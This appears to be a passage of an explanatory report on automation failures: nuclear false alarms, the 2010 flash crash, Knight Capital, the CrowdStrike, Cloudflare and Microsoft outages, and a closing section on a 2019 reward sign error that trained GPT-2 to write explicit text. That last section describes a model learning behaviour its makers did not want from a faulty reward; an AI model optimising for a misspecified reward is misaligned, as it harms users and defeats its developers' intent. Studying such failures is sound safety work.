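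The result is very different in a crisis. If the daily chance of a real attack rises to 1 in 10,000, the same as the chance of a false alarm, then about half of the alarms on such days are real. Petrov's alarm came at a much tenser time than the one in 1979, so an officer who reasoned only from base rates would have had less reason to dismiss it.

A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable if it fails independently of the first. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on a given day, both will give one on the same day only once in 100 million days. With the original 0.1 per cent yearly chance of attack, more than 99 per cent of the alarms given by both sensors would then be real. But if one false alarm in 100 comes from a fault that affects both sensors, such as an error in the computer that combines their data, the share of real alarms falls to about 73 per cent.

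### Whether the record is reassuring

None of these alarms led to a launch, which is some evidence that the checks work. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated NORAD in 1980, counted about 150 fairly serious false alarms in 18 months. Four of them led commanders to raise the alert level of bomber or missile crews. If each alarm had carried a 2 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war through all 150 would have been only about 5 per cent, so the average risk per alarm was probably below 2 per cent.

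But we can infer little about the worst alarms from the average. If four alarms each carry a 10 per cent chance of war, there is still about a 66 per cent chance that all four end peacefully. The record would then look the same as it does now, despite a roughly 34 per cent chance of war.

Another problem is that only survivors can examine the record. Lewis thought that if Petrov had followed the protocols, people today would be looking back on a nuclear war, "if any of us survived". If an alarm had led to a war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it as a failure, so people looking back will never find such a failure, whether the danger was tiny or large.

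This reply weakens the evidence for safety without showing that the risk was high. It is also strongest for a war that leaves no survivors. Historians would have survived a smaller nuclear war and written about it, so the absence of any such war is some evidence of safety. How far each alarm got is probably better evidence than the fact that people stopped it. The American alarms set crews and aircraft moving, but officers cancelled them after checking other sensors. The Soviet alarm is more worrying because so much depended on who was on duty. Even the American cases worried Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, who complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

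More capable software would have prevented some of these alarms. In 1960, a program that allowed for the position of the moon would have been enough. One that could reason about strategy might have inferred, as Petrov did, that hardly anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Better software would have helped less in 1979. The training exercise data depicted a realistic attack, and a clever program would also have concluded that the attack was real unless it checked where the data came from. People also trust better systems more. Petrov doubted Oko partly because he knew it had flaws. If it had been right for twenty years, he would have had less reason to doubt its false alarm.

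### Promises of human control

Governments have since promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in September 2025 that any such decision must rest with humans, not machines.

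During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A communication channel could help in a false alarm by letting one side ask the other what was happening, but only if it believed the answer.

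Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also made a narrower statement, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Trump said more vaguely that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

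Neither side put the military agreement in writing. In China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Trump and Xi also agreed to a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. The declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI or human control. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that it also contains no steps for managing those risks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump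 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement on military AI would work.

Even under a written promise in Bessent's words, a person would count as "involved" whether they had thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation or half an hour and the chance to telephone a radar station. The promise would rule out a machine that launches a nuclear attack by itself, but it is less clear whether an automatic missile defence would count as a major military action. The promise would also not prevent errors in the information people receive. In all four false alarms, humans already controlled the weapons, and the danger was that they would believe the computer.

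## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Unlike the nuclear warning systems, the programs that did much of the share trading by 2010 acted without a person's decision, because they traded within milliseconds and nobody had time to approve each order. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, and investigators explained the crash without finding a bug in any program. On 1 August 2012 a bug at the broker Knight Capital cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

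### The flash crash

The standard account of the 2010 crash is a joint report by staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The staff released it on 30 September 2010, though some secondary accounts give the wrong date. It forms part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

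*Crash Cart*, by the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010), recalls that economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 that day.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) names the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, and that ignored price and how long the sale was taking. According to the joint report, the company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, but partly by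 hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on the day of the crash.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and hold what they buy only briefly. Other buyers bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon held as much as they were willing to and began selling too, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

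By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent, nearly all of it in the last three and a half minutes. Orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number early that day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then climbed nearly back to where it had started by 3:08. The fund's program kept selling for several minutes while prices rose, so its sales could not have caused the fall without a shortage of buyers.

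The prices of some individual shares moved far more erratically. Aldrich and colleagues cite Accenture, a consulting company, which traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. Someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors who had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

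That makes the harm hard to quantify. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) puts the sell-off at $1 trillion, but nearly all of that value came back the same afternoon. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, at prices not quite low enough for the exchanges to cancel the trades.

### How an order tied to volume speeds up

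Suppose that investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. A program told to sell 75,000 contracts at 9 per cent of trading volume would sell 900 a minute and take 83 minutes. If other trading programs pass another 40,000 contracts a minute back and forth among themselves, volume rises to 50,000 a minute. The program then sells 4,500 a minute and finishes in 17 minutes, although no additional investors want to own the contracts.

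The order's own sales can supply the extra volume. Suppose the order sells 900 contracts in the first minute, and each contract it sells changes hands five times within a minute, counting the first sale. This adds 4,500 trades to the usual 10,000, so the order sells 1,305 contracts in the second minute and 1,487 in the third. Its sales then level off at about 1,640 a minute. If each contract changes hands 12 times instead, sales rise from 900 to 1,872, then 2,922, then 4,056, and keep growing until the order is finished.

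The threshold is about 11 changes of hands. At that rate, 100 sales produce about 1,100 trades, and 9 per cent of 1,100 is roughly the original 100. The Morris worm's one-in-seven rule created a similar threshold.

The example leaves out the other sellers. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, which by itself would make an order set at 9 per cent of volume sell about eight times as fast. But it also found that, near the bottom, investors who were reducing their holdings sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute. The fund had averaged about 2,600 a minute on the way down, so its order, though large, was probably a minority of the selling at that point.

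Traders normally take high volume as a sign that a large sell order will find buyers easily. On 6 May the volume was high because the same contracts were traded repeatedly. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes how this apparent ease of trading led large sell orders to go through faster.

### Feedback between programs

Some automated trading steadies prices. Market makers, firms that offer to buy when others want to sell and to sell when others want to buy, counteract price movements, whereas programs that buy rising shares and sell falling ones amplify them. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) explains these effects as negative and positive feedback. A market can switch from negative to positive feedback within minutes if the market makers leave.

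Most firms' programs automatically stopped trading when the sudden price change exceeded their risk limits, and several firms withdrew because they no longer trusted their data. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, but each withdrawal left fewer buyers, so the next sale moved the price further and probably pushed other firms past their limits.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They counted 16 high-frequency accounts, whose trades made up about 29 per cent of the day's volume. Together they rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they could pass along the fund's 75,000 contracts but not absorb them. Their programs also tended to buy the last few contracts on offer at one price just before the price moved, or to sell to the last few buyers, which slightly speeds up the move. This does little harm on a calm day, but it makes the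 fall steeper when nearly everyone is selling.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had worsened the crash without causing it. As prices fell, these traders adjusted their holdings much as they had on the previous three days. This is the best evidence that the crash did not require a bug, because the programs were doing what they usually did in a market where that had become dangerous. However, the joint report drew on an early version of this analysis, so the two do not independently confirm each other. The account records are also confidential, so outside researchers may never be able to check the results.

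Simulations give some independent support. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), each fast trader decides whether to buy or sell by a simulated coin toss, and the market still crashes occasionally. One reason is that chance matters more in small groups. If 20 fast traders are active, the probability that all of them sell is about one in a million, but with four it is one in 16. Aldrich and colleagues built a different model, in which crashes become more likely the more fast traders outnumber investors who care what the shares are worth. These models show that ordinary trading rules can produce a crash, but not that such rules caused the 2010 crash.

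### The dispute over causes and the Sarao case

Chilton thought there was "no one culprit", and most later research supports this, though findings differ on how fragile the market already was. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, a 2012 study of smaller crashes in single shares, summarises work by Easley and colleagues, who found that orders had become increasingly "toxic" before the crash, meaning that market makers were trading more often with better-informed traders. Market makers lose money on such trades, so they had good reason to leave the market even before the $4.1 billion order arrived.

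In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London as the only employee of his own company. Miedema and Lynch report in *U.K. speed trader arrested over role in 2010 'flash crash'* that this was the first time American regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash. The regulators accused Sarao of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them. A large false order to sell makes other traders expect the price to fall, so they sell, and the spoofer can buy from them at a lower price.

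Sarao hired programmers to automate this. Their program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that almost nobody bought from them. Sarao switched it on and off with a mouse click. According to the findings he admitted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the program ran without a break from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the crash. Its orders were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the visible orders to sell. When he cancelled them, they nearly equalled all the visible orders to buy.

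The timing is evidence against blaming Sarao for the crash. The steepest part of the fall began a minute or two after he switched the program off, when the pressure from it should have eased. He kept placing other false orders by hand until 2:45, and his earlier orders may already have driven some buyers away. But Aldrich and colleagues found little or no connection between orders so far from the current price and later price changes. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash, although they could not rule out that some programs were monitoring the market for the kind of imbalance his orders created.

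Sarao's admissions do not settle his role in the crash either. In a settlement, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders and creating artificial prices that day. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) links this to the crash by adding the regulators' earlier finding that such an imbalance had contributed to the loss of buyers. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and, having spent four months in a London jail in 2015, was sentenced to one year's home detention.

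The crash involved both misuse and faulty design, even if Sarao's part was small. Spoofing works on trading programs because their designers let them treat every visible order as genuine information about supply and demand. Sarao's tool was a modest addition to ordinary trading software and had no understanding of markets. The fund's managers meant no harm, but their order shocked the market much more than his spoofing did.

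### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the program's 2012 failure back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter in that code stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's original order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

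In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, which had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the technician's work.

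On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started the old code, which kept sending orders because it did not count the shares it had already traded. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

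Starting at about 8 a.m., an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff could see the positions growing but did not know where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

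The bug also disrupted other people's trading. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some traders got worse prices and others got better ones, but Knight suffered most of the damage. It ran short of the capital regulators require and merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following year.

Knight is a much better example of Marcus's small but costly bugs than the one he chose, the flash crash. Engineers could have prevented Knight's loss by correcting one program on one server. The flash crash had no equivalent line of code to correct. The danger came from how programs at many firms reacted to one another, so no firm could have found it by testing its own software.

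### Circuit breakers and limits on orders

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices move too far. The five-second pause in 2010 was one, and its timing suggests that it worked. It probably gave buyers a moment to notice the low prices and place orders. It can hardly have worked by slowing the fund's order, because five seconds without trading removes only about a twelfth of a minute's volume. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses to give buyers time to respond.

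Aldrich and colleagues are less certain that the pause alone caused the recovery. They noticed that published prices for a large fund tracking the S&P 500 became increasingly out of date during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, trades began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were old. Since the labels appeared shortly after the pause, the two effects are hard to separate, and both may have been necessary.

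American exchanges also have circuit breakers for the whole market, triggered when the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes and the third ends it for the day. On 6 May 2010 the broad indices fell 9 to 10 per cent at their lowest, which was large enough to trigger the first of these. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market hit the 7 per cent trigger four times. The MWCB Working Group, set up to review the system, concluded that the pauses seemed to calm the market without doing harm. This is more a judgement than a measurement, because nobody can rerun those days without the pauses. March 2020 was also a different kind of shock. A pause can interrupt programs that are reacting to one another, but it could not remove the real reason investors had to sell in 2020.

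Regulators introduced a system called limit up-limit down for single shares, which keeps trades within a band around the recent price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. It would have blocked the sale of Accenture shares at one cent. A 2017 paper listed in the SEC's *Research and Analysis* found that large, sudden price reversals were less frequent under this system than before exchanges had any circuit breakers for single shares. Calmer markets in the later period could explain part of the difference.

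Circuit breakers would have done little for Knight, because a pause leaves a firm holding whatever it has already bought. A pre-trade limit checks each order before it reaches the exchange and blocks it if it looks like a duplicate or would take the firm past a set amount of money. The SEC had required brokers to have such limits since July 2011, under a rule it adopted six months after the flash crash. Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no program enforced it. If the final positions of $6.65 billion had built up evenly over 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. At that rate, even a $500 million limit for the whole firm would have stopped the orders in under four minutes. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

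The same limits would probably not have blocked the fund's order in 2010, because the fund placed it deliberately and could afford it.

### Whether more capable programs would have helped

A much more capable program might have detected by itself that something was wrong in both accidents, but a few lines of ordinary code would have been enough. The fund could have added a minimum price or a maximum speed to its order. The SEC noted that Knight lacked even a check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

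Smarter versions of the other programs in the flash crash could have shortened it or made it worse, depending on which skills improved. The high-frequency traders were already better than their competitors at anticipating the next price movement, and this skill steepened the fall. A program even better at avoiding losses would have stopped buying sooner. A program that could distinguish a shortage of buyers from bad news about the companies would have had a reason to buy Accenture long before it reached one cent, and enough such programs would have ended the crash earlier.

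## Faulty updates that spread worldwide: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

Knight Capital's bug ran on Knight's own servers, and Knight bore most of the cost. When thousands of organisations use the same software, one mistake by the supplier can stop all of them on the same day. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On 18 November 2025 an oversized file stopped most of the traffic through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Both companies' products include machine learning, but ordinary programming mistakes caused both outages.

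### Common-mode failure

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault disables many systems at once because they all contain the same part. Suppose three airlines use different booking programs, and each program fails independently on one day in 1,000. All three will fail together only once in a billion days, but if they all use the same program, they will fail together once in 1,000 days.

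Each airline still loses one day in 1,000 on average, but sharing the program makes the airlines' failures coincide, which is usually worse. If one airline's system fails, its passengers can book with the other two, but nobody can fly if all three fail at once. Shared faults weaken backups, just as they weakened the second sensor in a nuclear warning system.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. It compares the computer's activity with rules that describe suspicious behaviour, and CrowdStrike sends out new rules as attackers change their methods.

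In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The definition of the new rules had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the early rules all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never looked up the missing value.

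The tests missed the mistake because they also used a wildcard for the 21st value. A separate program checked new rules before release, but it was written on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific match for the 21st value. Falcon looked in memory where that value should have been, found a number that was not a valid address, and tried to read from it as if it were one.

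If an ordinary program does this, Windows closes it and the rest of the computer keeps working. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe every other program and block malicious ones. Windows cannot safely continue after such an error in the kernel, so it shuts down the whole machine. Falcon also loads early when a computer starts, to catch malicious software that does the same, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gives separate instructions for computers that could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file.

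CrowdStrike distributed the faulty file for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines or computers that were offline during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total. The effects were disproportionate because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. The outage grounded flights, took television channels off air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*.

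The repair was simple. According to GeekWire, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file. But staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless their organisation could automate it, TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports. If half of the estimated 8.5 million devices each needed 15 minutes of someone's time, the work took more than a million hours. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

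Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at $500 million, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024). Delta had a reason to estimate high, because it was preparing to seek damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. But the figure covers only one airline, so the worldwide loss must have been larger.

Falcon contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty rules as "separate and distinct" from them. CrowdStrike has an interest in saying so because it sells AI. Still, the technical explanation supports the claim, since the same miscount would have crashed a kernel program with no AI in it.

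CrowdStrike released its AI models more carefully than the file that failed. The models came with new versions of Falcon, which CrowdStrike tried on its own computers and then on those of early adopters before offering them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The file that failed contained new rules for detecting attacks, which CrowdStrike sent to all customers at once because a rule against a new attack is most useful before the attack spreads. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines and waited ten minutes, perhaps only 85,000 computers would have crashed. It has since started releasing new rules in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

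### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's computers relay traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score every page request by how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated program. Website owners can use the scores to block bots. The model depends on a file listing its features, the traits of a request used to calculate the score. Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

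Cloudflare (2025) says that its engineers changed the permissions in a database at 11:05 UTC so that users could see descriptions of some underlying tables they could already use. The program that produced the feature file queried the database for all the columns of a table with a certain name, without specifying which part of the database to search. After the change, the query also returned duplicate columns, and the file more than doubled in size.

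The software that handles Cloudflare's traffic reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model was using about 60, and doubling that to about 120 would not have exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the faulty file contained more than 200 features but does not explain the difference.

The effect depended on the version of the traffic software. The newer version stopped working, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away many real people.

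The limit was a sensible precaution against one component using too much memory, and CrowdStrike's code had lacked a check of this kind. But Cloudflare's programmers had not provided for a file that failed the check. If the software had kept using the previous file, the websites would have stayed up, with bot detection a few minutes out of date.

The model did not misjudge anything. Even the false scores of zero arose because the older software failed to generate scores properly, and a much better model would have failed in the same way. Machine learning contributed only indirectly, because the model needed fresh data every few minutes. Cloudflare had therefore built a system to deliver files to every machine on its network almost immediately, and that system delivered the faulty file just as fast.

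### Why Cloudflare suspected an attack

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, according to Cloudflare's timeline, although the text of the same account gives the start as 11:20. Staff were investigating by 11:32 and first suspected that attackers were flooding the network with traffic from many computers, as had happened several times in the preceding weeks.

An attack seemed plausible because the errors came and went, whereas a broken program usually stays broken. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database had produced it. Websites repeatedly failed and recovered as a result. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, so some staff thought that somebody was attacking both.

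At 13:05 staff reduced the damage by letting two affected services bypass the newer software. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had installed an old one across the network and most traffic was flowing again. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

### Microsoft, 12–13 November 2026

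Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, had a much longer outage a year later. It lasted almost 18 hours, according to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from many internet providers. Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received at least 1,000 complaints from each of more than 90 countries and territories.

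A bug in a July update to the gateway servers, which connect users to Exchange, caused the outage. Under heavy load, parts of a server's processor got stuck waiting for one another. The problem was worse on processors with more cores, the units that work in parallel. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had tested the update mainly on weaker servers with fewer cores, so the bug went unnoticed for more than three months.

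On 12 November the load on the gateway's servers rose because nearly 14 per cent of its capacity was out of service, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams meeting software to them, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft first blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated problem, but its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. The report says the servers would normally have coped with all three conditions together without the bug.

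With 14 per cent of servers missing, each of the others has to carry about 16 per cent more traffic. Whenever an overloaded server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the rest and made them more likely to fail. More than 80 per cent of the servers eventually stopped responding, and spreading normal traffic over the remaining fifth would give each five times its usual load. The outage was therefore both a common-mode failure and a runaway process, whereas CrowdStrike's file had crashed each computer separately, without one crash making another more likely. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain such failures, but the overload spread from one partition to another. At half of the 32 locations where Infoblox saw traffic collapse, traffic had fallen to less than half its normal level within 14 minutes.

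Restarting the servers did not help, because phones and email programs kept trying to reconnect and overwhelmed each server as it came back. Connection attempts rose as high as 68 per cent above the expected level, while responses fell to about 73 per cent below it. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the overload sustains itself after the original cause has gone. Cloudflare had a milder failure of this kind after its main repair, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the control panel its customers use. Microsoft also had no quick way to undo a change from several months earlier, so its engineers had to write a new update.

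The Microsoft outage was one of several in the United States that week, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking and reported that the outages appeared unrelated. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker that they were cascading failures, a decades-old problem that had nothing to do with AI-written code. Walker wrote that AI might still matter indirectly, because companies are hurrying to repair security holes before attackers find them with AI, and engineers now produce code faster than others can review it. Both pressures could make bugs more common, but the article gives no evidence that either caused the Microsoft bug.

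### What limits the damage

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file faster than Cloudflare did, but recovery took far longer. Cloudflare controlled all the affected machines and could repair them remotely. Its staff spent most of an hour preparing to restore an old file, and most traffic returned within minutes after they tested it successfully. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair many of their computers one by one. If a program can still start and reach the network after a bad update, its maker can send a fix as quickly as it sent the update.

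Releasing updates in stages limits how many machines a fault reaches, if the fault appears early. A staged release would have worked well against CrowdStrike's file, which crashed computers almost immediately. It would probably not have exposed Microsoft's bug, because the July update ran worldwide for months before the load was high enough to trigger the bug.

Some harm also depends on whether people can carry on safely without the failed system. On 13 November 2026, a flood of data disrupted radar feeds and communications at 17 of the 22 American centres that control aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely because some radios and radar feeds still worked, according to the agency's statement, printed in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground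 Stop*. The FAA had not established the root cause when it issued the statement, but CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* cites unnamed sources who blamed a network update.

The damage one fault can do at once depends on how concentrated the suppliers are. The number of machines is a poor guide, as CrowdStrike's share of under 1 per cent shows. Splitting the same customers among ten suppliers with different software would make a simultaneous failure very unlikely. It might also make failures more frequent, because a large supplier can afford more testing and can send a security repair to everyone within the hour. If the small suppliers failed twice as often, each customer would lose twice as many days but would hardly ever lose the same day as everybody else. That could be worthwhile for hospitals or airlines, which rely on one another as backups.

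Customers can get some of the same protection by keeping an alternative ready. During the Microsoft outage, Teams and several other services switched to a different gateway and largely kept working, while Exchange had no other gateway to switch to. An alternative gives less protection if it has the same fault. Both versions of Cloudflare's traffic software read the same oversized file, so falling back to the older one reduced the damage but did not end it.

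More capable AI would have made little difference to the programs that failed, but it might have helped the people who wrote them. A good coding model could have detected the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values in CrowdStrike's software, as could a simple automatic count, which CrowdStrike wrote on the day of the crash. More capable AI could also increase the danger by encouraging more organisations to rely on the same few models. A faulty update to a widely used model might leave every copy running but making the same wrong decisions, and people would probably take longer to notice that than a blank screen.

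## Training errors that reward the wrong behaviour

The bugs at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare stopped programs from working, but a bug in the training of an AI model can leave the software running normally while the model learns to do something its makers did not want. Much of this training works by trial and error. The model produces an answer, another program scores it, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the scores are wrong, the model learns the wrong behaviour.

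### The sign error of 2019

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI tried to teach a version of GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict text from web pages, to continue stories cheerfully. Human raters read four continuations of a short passage and picked the most positive and happy one (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). A second model, called the reward model, learned from these choices to predict which continuations the raters would prefer. GPT-2 then practised by writing about two million continuations, which the reward model scored.

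A high score was not enough by itself. When the researchers tried an automatic scorer with no other restriction, the model strung together pleasant words, such as "Love this ride instantly", that made no sense. They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the kind of text the original GPT-2 would write:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

- x is the opening passage and y is the continuation.
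- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the continuation.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y after x.
- ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have done so.
- log is the natural logarithm.
- β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty.
- R(x, y) is the total that training tries to increase.

If the new model is ten times as likely as the original to write a continuation, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the penalty is about 2.3β. The average of this logarithm over the new model's continuations is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so researchers call the penalty a KL penalty. The formula is still in use, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls it the canonical reward function for language models.

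When the researchers reorganised their code, they introduced a bug that "flipped the sign of the reward". They wrote that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug "also flipped the sign of ...". This wording is confusing, because reversing both terms once would reward the model for drifting as far as possible from normal text. Probably the first flip reversed the whole total, including the penalty, and the second turned the penalty back, so the model got −r(x, y) with the usual penalty. Jai and Writer's *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an educational video, reconstructs the bug the same way but notes that OpenAI never published the exact details.

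Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Continuation | Score | Penalty | Correct total | Whole total reversed | Only the score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| Fluent but offensive sentence | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 | −6 |

With the correct formula, the cheerful sentence wins. If the whole total is reversed, gibberish wins, and the failure is obvious. If only the score is reversed, the winner is a well-written sentence of the kind raters liked least.

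Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative. The model soon learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was.

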